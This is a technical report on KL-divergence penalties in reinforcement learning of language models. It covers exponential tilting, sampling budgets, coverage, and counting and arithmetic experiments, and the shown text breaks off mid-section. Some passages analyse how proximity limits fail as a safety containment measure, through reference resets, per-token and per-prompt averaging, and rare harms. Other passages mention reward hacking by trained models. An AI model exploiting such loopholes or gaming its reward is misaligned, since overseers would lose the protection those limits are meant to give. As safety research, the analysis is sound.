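# Staying Close to a Pretrained Model While Learning New Capabilities

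## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when a developer trains a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers often add a rule that keeps the model close to its starting point during RL, partly to preserve the skills it learned in pretraining and partly to keep the scoring procedure from pushing it into bad behaviour. It is unclear how far such a rule limits what a model can learn and whether it could keep a much more capable system safe, two questions that are closely connected.

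### How reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). To generate text, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The *pretrained prior* is the set of probabilities that a pretrained model gives to possible outputs before any further training.

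That prior reflects documents, which seldom look like answers to requests. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pretrained model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of the presidency and stops. The fact was available to both models, but further training changed which continuation was likely.

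RL makes such changes in a loop. It samples answers to a prompt, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) examines this loop step by step. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, such as by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each sampled answer against the others to the same prompt. If all of them fail, or all succeed, the comparison gives no signal for adjusting the parameters. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves in 20 to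 80% of attempts.

The model that a round of RL starts from is its *base model*, which may be purely pretrained or already fine-tuned. The probability it gives to the target behaviour matters a great deal when rewards are all-or-nothing. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one exact line from a film. Qwen2-7B, which began with a probability of about 3.5%, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the line. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B began at about 0.5% and never learned it. The researchers also found that a graded reward, which gives partial credit for coming closer to the target, can teach behaviour whose initial probability is negligible.

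### Why developers penalise distance

A reward only approximates what the developer wants, and RL is good at finding outputs that raise the reward without serving that goal. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and repeated rare tokens that raise a reward model's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a statistical reason for staying close. The penalty keeps the model's outputs near the data the reward model was trained on, because its scores are unreliable far from that data.

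Forgetting is another reason to stay close to the pretrained model. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the loss of old skills closely tracked how far the model had moved from its starting point (R² = 0.96), even though the researchers measured that movement only on prompts from the new task.

The usual remedy is to train for

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

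The *reference model* is the model from which training measures distance. A *KL penalty* discourages moving away from it, with a strength set by β, whereas a *KL budget* sets a hard limit on the distance. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that the penalty method was earlier called "conservative fine-tuning". The reference is usually the base model, but *ARMOR* (2026), a study of unstable RL runs, uses the best model reached so far. If the reference is repeatedly reset in this way, a model could move far from where it started through a series of small steps.

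KL divergence itself measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a problem that the reference model answers correctly with probability 0.001 and wrongly with probability 0.999, and suppose that training raises the chance of a correct answer to 0.5. The divergence from the trained model to the reference is

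0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 2.76 nats.

With the two models swapped, it is

0.999 ln(0.999 / 0.5) + 0.001 ln(0.001 / 0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats.

So the measure is not a true distance, because it depends on direction. The gap also widens as the reference probability falls. If the reference gave the correct answer a chance of only one in a million, the first figure would rise to 6.21 nats and the second would stay at 0.69. (These sums lump all correct answers together. The divergence over complete texts can be larger, never smaller.)

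Penalties in RL normally use the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference, and this report uses that direction unless stated otherwise. The penalty is large when the trained model does what the reference model almost never does, which is what a safety measure needs. It is much smaller when the trained model drops something the reference does often. For example, cutting a behaviour's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 adds only 0.69 nats. *ARMOR* notes that a model can therefore collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the reference already contained them.

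Lambert lists several reasoning models, including Magistral and Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers removed the penalty to allow more exploration. They did so as training runs grew longer and checkable rewards proved harder to exploit. Even without the penalty, the model learns from answers it generates itself, so each update tends to stay near its current behaviour, and the model can remain close to its base.

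### The dilemma

*Containment by proximity* is the proposal to keep a trained model safe by keeping it close to a trusted base model. If the base model would almost never sabotage a power grid, a tight limit on divergence from it should ensure that the trained model almost never would either.

KL divergence contains no term for harm. If the reference model gives a cure and a catastrophe the same probability, and training raises both equally, they add the same amount to the divergence. A limit tight enough to exclude unprecedented harm may therefore exclude unprecedented benefit too, and loosening it enough to allow real discoveries may also allow the harm. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) accepts the lost benefit as a drawback of the method and argues that the protection can still fail when the base model merely imitates a trusted agent.

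This is a practical dilemma rather than an impossibility proof. It would disappear if useful discoveries reliably required fewer nats than disasters, since a developer could then set the budget between the two. But some harmful acts are simple and some discoveries are long chains of improbable steps, so developers can't assume that ordering. Choosing the penalty's strength is also a practical problem. In *ARMOR*'s experiments, a very strong penalty kept training stable only by constraining the model so tightly that it could not explore enough to improve.

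### Three senses of "new"

Much of the disagreement about whether RL can get beyond its base model comes from the word "new", which has at least three meanings.

A behaviour can be *new to this model*. Clay and colleagues also prepared versions of their models in which fine-tuning had pushed the probability of the film line to nearly zero. If one of those versions learned the line, it would gain an ability it lacked, even though web text quotes the line widely.

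A behaviour can be *absent from the training data*. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned two functions, f and g, separately. The researchers knew the answers for the combination f(g(x)) but withheld it from the model, then used RL to teach it to combine the functions.

A behaviour can also be *new to humanity*, like the strategies that game-playing agents have discovered in Go. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this example with current language-model training.

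A behaviour can be new in one of these senses but not in another. A pretrained model can easily write a sentence that appears nowhere in its data, yet it may be unable to reproduce a proof that its data contained. With released models, outsiders often cannot tell which sense applies. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) raises this problem, noting that when a trained model shows a new behaviour, it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked it, produced it rarely, or had met it in pretraining.

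A related term, *out-of-distribution*, means unlike the training data in a stated respect. Twenty-digit sums are out-of-distribution in length for a model trained only on sums of up to ten digits, even though people already know how to do them.

For containment, the first sense matters most, because the trust depends on what this particular base model would do. A dangerous act can be well known to people and still be very different from what the base model usually does. The hope for scientific benefit depends on the third sense.

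### Elicitation, creation and the sampling budget

Calling a behaviour new to a model requires a test of what the model could do before. The model's *support*, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero, is too broad to serve as that test. Language models generally give every token at least a little probability, so the support includes nearly every possible text, even proofs that the model would not produce in the lifetime of the universe. If every token in a 500-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the model would still produce that exact answer only about once in 10²³ attempts. It can nevertheless solve a problem fairly often, because a great many different wordings count as correct.

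*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) instead proposes *accessible support*, the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice within a finite budget of sampling or search. *Elicitation* makes a behaviour in that set more reliable, while *creation* adds a behaviour from outside it. Li and Liu refine this distinction into four regimes. The name of the training method does not determine whether a capability is elicited or created, since imitating examples from a stronger model can create one and RL can merely elicit one.

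Researchers usually probe accessible support with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, when p is 0.001, pass@1 is 0.1% and pass@1024 is about 64%. *Coverage* is the share of problems in a benchmark that a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples.

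Qu contrasts a solution that turns up once in five attempts with one that turns up once in 100,000. The formula shows how differently the two would fare in a test, with the 0.001 case between them:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 20% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
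| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.06% | 1.0% | 63% |

Suppose that RL makes the rarest of these solutions reliable. A researcher who drew 1,024 samples from the base model would probably see no success and conclude that RL created the capability, while one who drew a million would almost certainly see a success and conclude that RL elicited it. As Qu says, finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. At the usual 95% confidence, 1,024 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 0.3%.

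*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a pretrained model could sometimes solve problems that RL appeared to have taught it. The study took 29 grade-school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Those results came from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and so yields a single answer. When the researchers instead drew 64 random samples per problem from the model before RL, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single random sample was 23.5%.

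Raising the budget also makes it more likely that a model reaches a correct answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly would be right with probability 0.001, so with 1,024 attempts at each problem it would "solve" about 64% of them without doing any mathematics. Real models do not guess uniformly, but the risk is serious enough that Yue and colleagues read a sample of the successful solutions by hand.

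A claim that RL elicited or created a capability therefore needs a stated sampling budget, a stated sampling method and some check on the reasoning. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) meet the first requirement in *The Invisible Leash?* by counting the problems a model gains and loses at stated budgets. The sampling budget matters for harmful behaviour too. A base model that does something dangerous once in 100,000 attempts would pass a test of 1,024 samples about 99% of the time, but a service handling a million similar requests should expect the behaviour about ten times, even before any increase from RL.

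## Mathematical analysis: what a limit on divergence allows

A behaviour that a base model shows once in 10,000 attempts can become the model's usual behaviour after RL, even if training penalises divergence. How common it can become depends on its probability in the base model, its reward and the strength of the penalty. An exact formula describes this for an idealised training run, in which the model can take on any distribution of outputs.

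### The optimum of penalised training

Fix one prompt. Let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to a complete response y, let r(y) be the reward for that response, and let π(y) be the trained model's probability for it. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / q(y)).

The solution multiplies each base probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

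π\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/q(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof, and Li and Liu derive the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The reweighting is called an exponential tilt.

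Korbak, Perez and Buckley, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an instance of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. On this reading, the penalty keeps the output varied. If one text has the highest reward, a model that produces only that text maximises the unpenalised objective, even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward.

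A developer could sample from the tilted distribution π\* without any training, by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding each one with a probability that rises as its reward falls. The reference model could therefore produce any response that π\* can, given enough attempts and a reliable grader.

### A worked example, with a moving reference

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The tilt multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It raises a base success probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 69%, but raises one of 1 in 100 million to only about 0.02%.

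If the developer then makes the trained model the new reference and repeats the process, the odds rise by another factor of 22,000, and the behaviour that began with a probability of 1 in 100 million reaches about 83%.

| Base probability of success | After one round | After a reset and a second round | Divergence needed for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 4.6 nats |
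| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | over 99.9% | 9.2 nats |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02% | 83% | 18.4 nats |

The change is abrupt. At this β, success becomes more likely than failure when its base probability passes about 1 in 22,000. Li and Liu use log-odds to make the general point that a rare response becomes more likely than a common one once its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it was in the base model. A small change in reward or penalty can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability.

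Two rounds at β = 0.1 with a reset between them have the same ideal result as one round at β = 0.05, so each reset loosens the limit. Anyone who measures only against the current reference will also underestimate the total movement. In the 1-in-100-million case, the first round moves the model by about 0.002 nats and the second by about 6.5, yet the final model is 14.8 nats from the original. A developer who wants to know the total distance has to keep the original model and measure against it. ProRL, a long RL run on a reasoning model, reset its reference periodically.

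The same β can also have very different effects in different algorithms. GRPO standardises its rewards by subtracting the average for the prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the effect for 0/1 rewards. If the current model succeeds with probability p, the gap between the scores for success and failure is 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1. The gap is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is 2, and reaches about 10 at p = 0.01. In Mroueh's idealised version, an update with β = 0.1 therefore multiplies the reference odds by at least e²⁰, about 485 million, which is as much as both rounds in the table combined, without a reset.

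Mroueh assumes that each update finds the exact optimum and leaves out clipping, a rule in GRPO that restricts how far a single update can move the model. The calculation also uses the true success rate, whereas a training run estimates it from a small group of samples. If a rare success never appears in those samples, training can't give it the enormous boost that the calculation predicts.

### The price of rare behaviour

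A hard KL budget leads to the same kind of solution as a penalty. Wu and colleagues show that the cheapest way to raise the success rate to a chosen target is again an exponential tilt. If an event has base probability p, raising it to probability ρ requires a divergence of at least

ρ ln(ρ/p) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − p)).

When ρ is 1, this reduces to ln(1/p). Making a one-in-a-million event certain therefore requires a divergence of 13.8 nats, and each further factor of ten in rarity adds only 2.3. A limit on divergence can therefore still allow very rare events to become certain.

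Partially increasing an event's probability requires even less divergence. A limit of one nat allows a one-in-a-million event to rise to about 9.5%. For the same limit to guarantee that some catastrophic response stayed below 1%, the base model would have to give that response a probability below about 10⁻⁴⁶, which would be very hard to establish by testing. Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns a further difficulty with base models that imitate a trusted agent.

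A much smaller limit would be a serious constraint. With 0.01 nats for a whole response, the probability of an event could rise from 0.1% to only about 0.8%. A limit of 0.01 nats *per token* is much looser, because the divergence over a complete response is the sum of the next-token divergences along it, averaged over the responses that the trained model writes. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 2,000 tokens has a divergence of 20 nats, enough to make a 1-in-485-million event certain. The per-token average also doesn't show where the change occurs. The same 20 nats could come from two tokens at 10 nats each, with no change at the other 1,998.

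Averaging over prompts raises a similar problem. The usual objective penalises the mean divergence across prompts. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) analyses an objective of this kind. Making a one-in-a-million response certain on one prompt in every thousand adds only about 0.014 nats to the mean divergence. A budget meant to exclude rare harms would therefore have to apply to whole responses, and to each prompt separately.

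### Zero probability and the sampling barrier

The tilt multiplies base probabilities, so an output with probability zero stays at zero. Wu and colleagues prove a corresponding result for training on the model's own samples. If the base model gives a correct solution a probability of exactly zero, RL with a checkable reward cannot discover it, because the model never produces the solution and so is never rewarded for it. So even with unlimited sampling, the trained model cannot solve a problem that the base model could never solve.

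This argument depends on some probabilities being exactly zero, but the softmax function, which turns a language model's scores into probabilities, always gives positive values. Sampling software can reintroduce zeros, since it often discards the least likely tokens at each step. Wu and colleagues accept this point and replace exact support with a practical threshold, such as a probability of 1 in 10,000.

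They also prove a bound on how much probability a response below the threshold can gain when the preceding model lies within a KL budget of δ nats. The bound contains the term √(2δ), which reaches 1 when δ is half a nat. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound gives no information from that point on. The divergence must be very small, far below the 20 nats of the long response above, for the bound to support the claim that RL stays within the base model's practical reach.

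Sampling is a more serious obstacle than the limit on divergence. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, while the divergence required grows as log(1/p). A one-in-a-million behaviour therefore requires only 13.8 nats of divergence but takes about a million attempts to find.

Suppose GRPO draws 16 answers per prompt and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being correct. About 99.8% of the groups then contain no correct answer and so provide no signal. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, only about one group in six million would contain a correct answer. Clay and colleagues saw this failure in their experiments with the film line. The original Qwen3-8B produced the line in none of 10,000 test samples, and it still produced none after training with the all-or-nothing reward. When they first fine-tuned the model to produce the line 43% of the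 time, RL raised the rate to 100%.

### Four regimes

What RL can do with a behaviour therefore depends on how the base model could reach it. Li and Liu distinguish four situations.

In *demonstration-covered elicitation*, the base model already produces the behaviour often, and the training data contain plenty of examples of it. Much instruction-following and formatting falls into this category. In this case, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and RL have similar effects because both make an existing behaviour more reliable.

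*Tail reweighting* concerns behaviour that rarely appears in a single answer but does appear under repeated sampling, where a grader can pick it out. The worked example of a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 69% is a case of this. Such a gain is easily mistaken for the creation of new behaviour. To test whether RL itself caused the gain, Li and Liu recommend comparing it with supervised fine-tuning on successful samples chosen by the same grader. Fine-tuning on ordinary demonstrations would be an unfair comparison because they may not contain the rare successes.

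In *barrier-crossing discovery*, the model must complete a series of unlikely intermediate steps to succeed, as in a long proof or a task with many tool calls. Ordinary sampling fails before completing the series. Training then needs a different way to generate attempts, such as a search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or information from outside the model.

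The last category, *unsupported regimes*, covers behaviour to which the base model gives zero probability. Imitation and reward have no examples of this behaviour to learn from until new data, tools or a different model provide them.

For a softmax model, the unsupported regime is a limiting case. Li and Liu acknowledge that the line between a tail and a barrier also depends on the sampling budget. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, the whole solution appears once in ten billion attempts. It lies in the tail for someone who can draw a hundred billion samples, but behind a barrier for nearly everyone else. If a grader could confirm each step before the model went on, each step would take about ten attempts and the whole solution about a hundred.

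### Coverage and the cost of exploration

Foster and colleagues generalise this comparison to algorithms that can request samples from a model and rewards from a grader, counting the two kinds of request separately. Their *coverage coefficient* is the largest value, over all responses y, of π\*(y)/q(y), the factor by which the ideal trained model raises the probability of y. It is also the average number of draws from the base model needed to produce one sample from the ideal trained model by rejection sampling. In the worked example with a base success rate of 1 in 10,000, the coefficient is about 6,900.

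They prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid a sampling requirement of this kind. Their construction hides a single good response to a single prompt. An algorithm can keep sampling until that response appears, or it can search the possible settings of the model's parameters, which takes computation that grows exponentially with their number. It could also grade a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, but this is infeasible for long texts. The result holds even if the algorithm can also sample from modified versions of the model. For a 0/1 reward, the penalty caps the coefficient at exp(1/β), but only because a strong penalty lowers the ideal model's success rate. If the original model succeeds 1 time in 100 million and β is 0.1, even the ideal model succeeds only 0.02% of the time.

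An algorithm can need far fewer grades than sampled responses. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that draws many responses from the base model but requests grades only for ones that differ informatively from those already graded. It uses these grades to estimate the rewards of other responses. This would help where a grade requires a laboratory test or an expert's time. The amount of computation needed to generate the responses still depends on coverage.

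Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse algorithms closer to those used in practice. They assume that each prompt has one correct response, N tokens long, with k choices for each token. If the base model gives that response probability α, training needs a number of graded attempts that grows roughly as 1/α. If the base model does no better than guessing, that number can grow as kᴺ. They prove that no other algorithm that receives rewards only for complete answers can do substantially better in the worst case.

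Rewarding each correct token reduces the worst-case requirement from about kᴺ to about N × k. With ten choices at each of ten positions, it falls from ten billion to one hundred. The base model then needs only a reasonable chance of getting the next token right, given a correct beginning. Foster and colleagues obtain a similar improvement for step-by-step exploration. These results depend on strong assumptions. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume a grader that identifies every correct beginning without error, whereas real problems have many valid routes and a plausible first step may not lead to a solution.

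Some experiments do find that partial credit helps. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, took hard mathematics problems that a fine-tuned model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A model trained with rewards for intermediate progress solved many of them, while training on final answers alone rarely reached such problems. (At 95% confidence, 256 failures rule out only success rates above about 1.2%, so the problems may still have been within the original model's reach.)

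Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, on a single contest problem that it solved in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to 10.2%. When a second model gave partial credit for reaching any of five parts of the solution, the rate rose to 92.2%. The researchers present this as evidence that RL can go beyond the base model's abilities. But at a 3.9% success rate, the model would already have solved the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time, so the experiment is good evidence that partial credit speeds up learning but much weaker evidence that it creates a new ability.

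*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that predicting the next token tends to give a model good coverage of high-quality responses, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining success. Two base models with similar pretraining scores could therefore differ in how much they gain from RL. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) finds that using the model's internal representations to seek out varied answers works better than random sampling for most combinations of model and task. The figure of 1/p attempts therefore applies to random sampling, and a well-guided search can sometimes succeed in fewer.

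### What the idealised results leave out

The formula for the optimum gives the result of perfect training, and real training may stop far short of it. At β = 0.1, a success rate of 3.9% should rise to about 99.9%, but in the contest problem, training on final answers left the rate at about 10%.

Real training can also do damage that the ideal version cannot. With a 0/1 reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is never less than 1. Wu and colleagues point out that pass@k therefore cannot fall for any number of samples. If a trained model can no longer solve problems that its base model could, the cause must be something the ideal version leaves out, such as noise from small groups of samples, or updates for one prompt that spoil the answers to another.

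Those side effects exist because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, whereas the derivation treats each prompt separately. Sharing parameters can also help. Suppose a model uses some method of checking its work in one attempt in ten on easy problems, but only one in a million on hard ones. Training on the easy problems may make the method habitual on hard problems too, and the model could then solve a hard problem without the million attempts that the sampling argument predicts. The base probability on the hard prompt would therefore underestimate what RL could achieve there.

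Theory does not guarantee such transfer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model shares its parameters across prompts, yet the exponential scaling remains in the worst case. But their analysis, like most of Foster and colleagues', covers only the training of a final linear layer on fixed features, so it does not apply to networks whose internal features change as they learn. A worst-case result also reveals little about how closely related ordinary problems are. Sharing parameters makes containment harder to measure, because a penalty computed on the training prompts does not directly limit how far the model moves on other prompts.

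Learning in small steps also weakens the sampling argument. The base model's probability determines how long the first success takes, but after each update the model samples from a new distribution. If training rewards partial progress, further progress depends on the current model's chance of taking the next step. Clay and colleagues saw a sign of this when they trained a version of the contest model to avoid the correct answer. It never recovered that answer, but under partial credit its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it was relearning parts of the solution. Setlur and Kumar describe another route, in which RL rewards a model for chaining skills it already has, such as attempting a solution, checking it and revising it. Longer chains succeed more often, so training favours them, until the model regularly writes sequences that its base model would almost never have produced.

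Training in small steps does not reduce the total divergence from the original model. If the base model would produce a ten-step solution once in ten billion attempts, making that solution certain requires a divergence of at least 23 nats, whether training finds it all at once or builds it up piece by piece. A limit measured from the fixed original model would still apply to all of that divergence, on every prompt where the developer measures it.

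## Controlled experiments on counting and arithmetic beyond the training range

The effect of RL on a behaviour depends on how likely the behaviour was beforehand, but outsiders usually can't check what a released model was pretrained on. Experiments on counting and arithmetic avoid this problem. The rule is known, a program can generate and mark unlimited problems, and adding a digit or an item makes a problem longer without changing the rule. Researchers who train a small model from scratch also know its training range exactly.

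### Addition past the longest training examples

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, pretrained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, only on worked examples of adding numbers of 1 to N digits, with every length equally common. They then applied RL to the addition of numbers with N+1 or N+2 digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

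The model writes its working in a fixed format called a scratchpad. For 1381 + 1328, it starts by copying both numbers as lists, [1,3,8,1] and [1,3,2,8], with an empty answer and a carry of 0. It adds the last digits, 1 + 8 + 0 = 9, and puts 9 in the answer. On the next line, it drops those digits, leaving [1,3,8] and [1,3,2], and adds 8 + 2 + 0 = 10, so it puts 0 in the answer and carries 1. Two more lines give 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the result is 2709.

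A model pretrained on numbers of up to three digits is familiar with each of these small sums, but it has never seen a list of more than three digits. It therefore tends to leave out a digit when it copies a four-digit number. In one failed example, a model pretrained on up to five digits closed the bracket where it should have written a comma and a sixth digit. Vassoyan and colleagues call such points *critical tokens*, and RL has to change little besides the model's predictions at these few tokens. The base model's predictions are much less certain there than elsewhere, and a mistake at one of them always led to a wrong answer.

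The models could already do some longer sums before RL. For two numbers of equal length, their accuracy was:

| Longest numbers in pretraining | Same length | One digit longer | Two digits longer | Three digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 digits | 98.9% | 48.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 digits | 96.4% | 78.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 11 digits | 91.2% | 75.1% | 30.7% | 0.2% |
| 13 digits | 93.0% | 88.9% | 67.7% | 20.4% |

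Models pretrained on longer numbers started RL with better performance but tended to plateau during it. The researchers suggest that a model with fewer early mistakes has less incentive to explore. The remaining mistakes, such as duplicated tokens, were also less uniform and may take much longer to correct than a misplaced bracket. A strong KL penalty may have contributed, although the same penalty applied to models pretrained on shorter numbers.

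The usual KL penalty has the same strength at every token, including the ones where the model has to break its habit. Vassoyan and colleagues instead multiplied the penalty at each token by Jᵇ, where

J = (H_max − H) / H_max.

H is the entropy of the base model's next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, and H_max is its maximum possible value. The certainty J is 1 when the base model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. The main comparison used an exponent b of 150, so a token with a certainty of 0.999 keeps about 86% of its penalty, while one with a certainty of 0.87 keeps less than a billionth. In the model pretrained on seven digits, certainty was extremely high on most tokens and about 0.13 lower on the critical ones. The weighting therefore removed almost all of the penalty where the model had to change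 and kept much of it elsewhere.

With N = 7 and RL on eight-digit numbers, the model with the weighted penalty clearly outperformed the one with the standard penalty. Its probability of getting two critical tokens right rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its starting level. In a second test, averaged over nine random seeds, the advantage was slight and the error margins were large. The advantage held for exponents from 10 to 500, but performance collapsed at 10,000, which removes nearly all the penalty even from a token with a certainty of 0.999. So the penalty seems to have been useful on the familiar parts of the working. Because both methods used the same coefficient, the weighted penalty was weaker overall, and a weaker standard penalty might have narrowed the gap.

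This experiment shows that a KL penalty can slow the learning of a longer procedure, but it is weaker evidence on whether RL can create an ability. The base model already got 48.8% of eight-digit sums right, so they were well within its accessible support. Raising an answer's probability from 48.8% to 100% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.7 nats. Nine-digit sums would have been a harder test, because the base model got none of 1,000 right.

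The weighting also complicates containment, because it loosens the limit wherever the base model is uncertain, which is often the case in unfamiliar situations. A developer who relied on closeness for safety would probably want the limit to hold most in those situations.

### Where counting stops

Counting identical items is simpler still, since each item adds one to the total. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examines what counting requires of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of d numbers. If d is at least as large as the number of different tokens, each token can have its own direction, and the network can keep a separate tally for each. With more kinds of token than dimensions, the tallies interfere. The network can still count by attending only to tokens that match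 the one being counted, but this method needs a layer whose width grows with the length of the text. Small transformers trained from scratch became less accurate at the predicted threshold, and they also failed on texts longer than those in training.

The type of network also affects generalization. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, found that traditional recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update an internal state, easily counted past their training range. Transformers depended on positional embeddings, which encode each token's place in the sequence.

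Large released models also miscount long lists. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a list, such as a's separated by commas, without tools. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to the limit, then collapsed over a narrow range of lengths. The limit also depended on the symbols. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with section signs.

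Across 77 of these models that can run with or without written reasoning, turning reasoning on used a median of 224 times as many tokens and left the median capacity unchanged. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a note such as "30 so far" helps little when nothing distinguishes the thirtieth item from the thirty-first. On tasks where the model could write down each intermediate value and find it again, three of the models handled loads several times their counting capacity.

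These results don't directly measure what RL adds, because outsiders don't know how far the models counted in training, and switching reasoning on or off compares two ways of running the same model, not a model before and after RL. Interpretations of the limit also differ, even between versions of the study. In May 2026, Dai and Fan concluded in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* that models cannot stably execute simple learned rules. In a later version, they more cautiously treat counting as a possible test of the ability to keep track of a long task, and say that the link to such tasks remains a hypothesis.

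An experiment with images has an exact training range, which the released models lack. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 black stones in pictures of a Go board. It counted stones perfectly up to 49, but its accuracy fell to zero from 50 onward. Many of its wrong answers were "49", the largest number it had been trained to give for a picture. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal image features could recover the right number up to 120. The model could also judge whether the number of stones in a picture matched the number of characters in a text, with over 70% accuracy across most of the range from 50 to 99. It therefore represented these larger quantities in pictures and could produce the number words for them in text, but had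 not learned to connect the two.

Pang and colleagues used only supervised training. If the model's randomly sampled answers were wrong as consistently as its most probable ones, RL with a 0/1 reward would have no correct answers to reinforce at 50 stones, even though the network already contained much of the necessary information.

It is very hard to find published experiments that apply RL to counting beyond a training range set by the researchers, and none of these counting studies does so. The best available evidence comes from other tasks that repeat a simple step.

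### Building up from short problems

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a model must follow a chain to its end. The prompt lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order and names a starting point, and the model must give the last point of the chain containing it. The reward depends only on the final answer. The model may write down intermediate points, and one solution is to follow the chain one point at a time.

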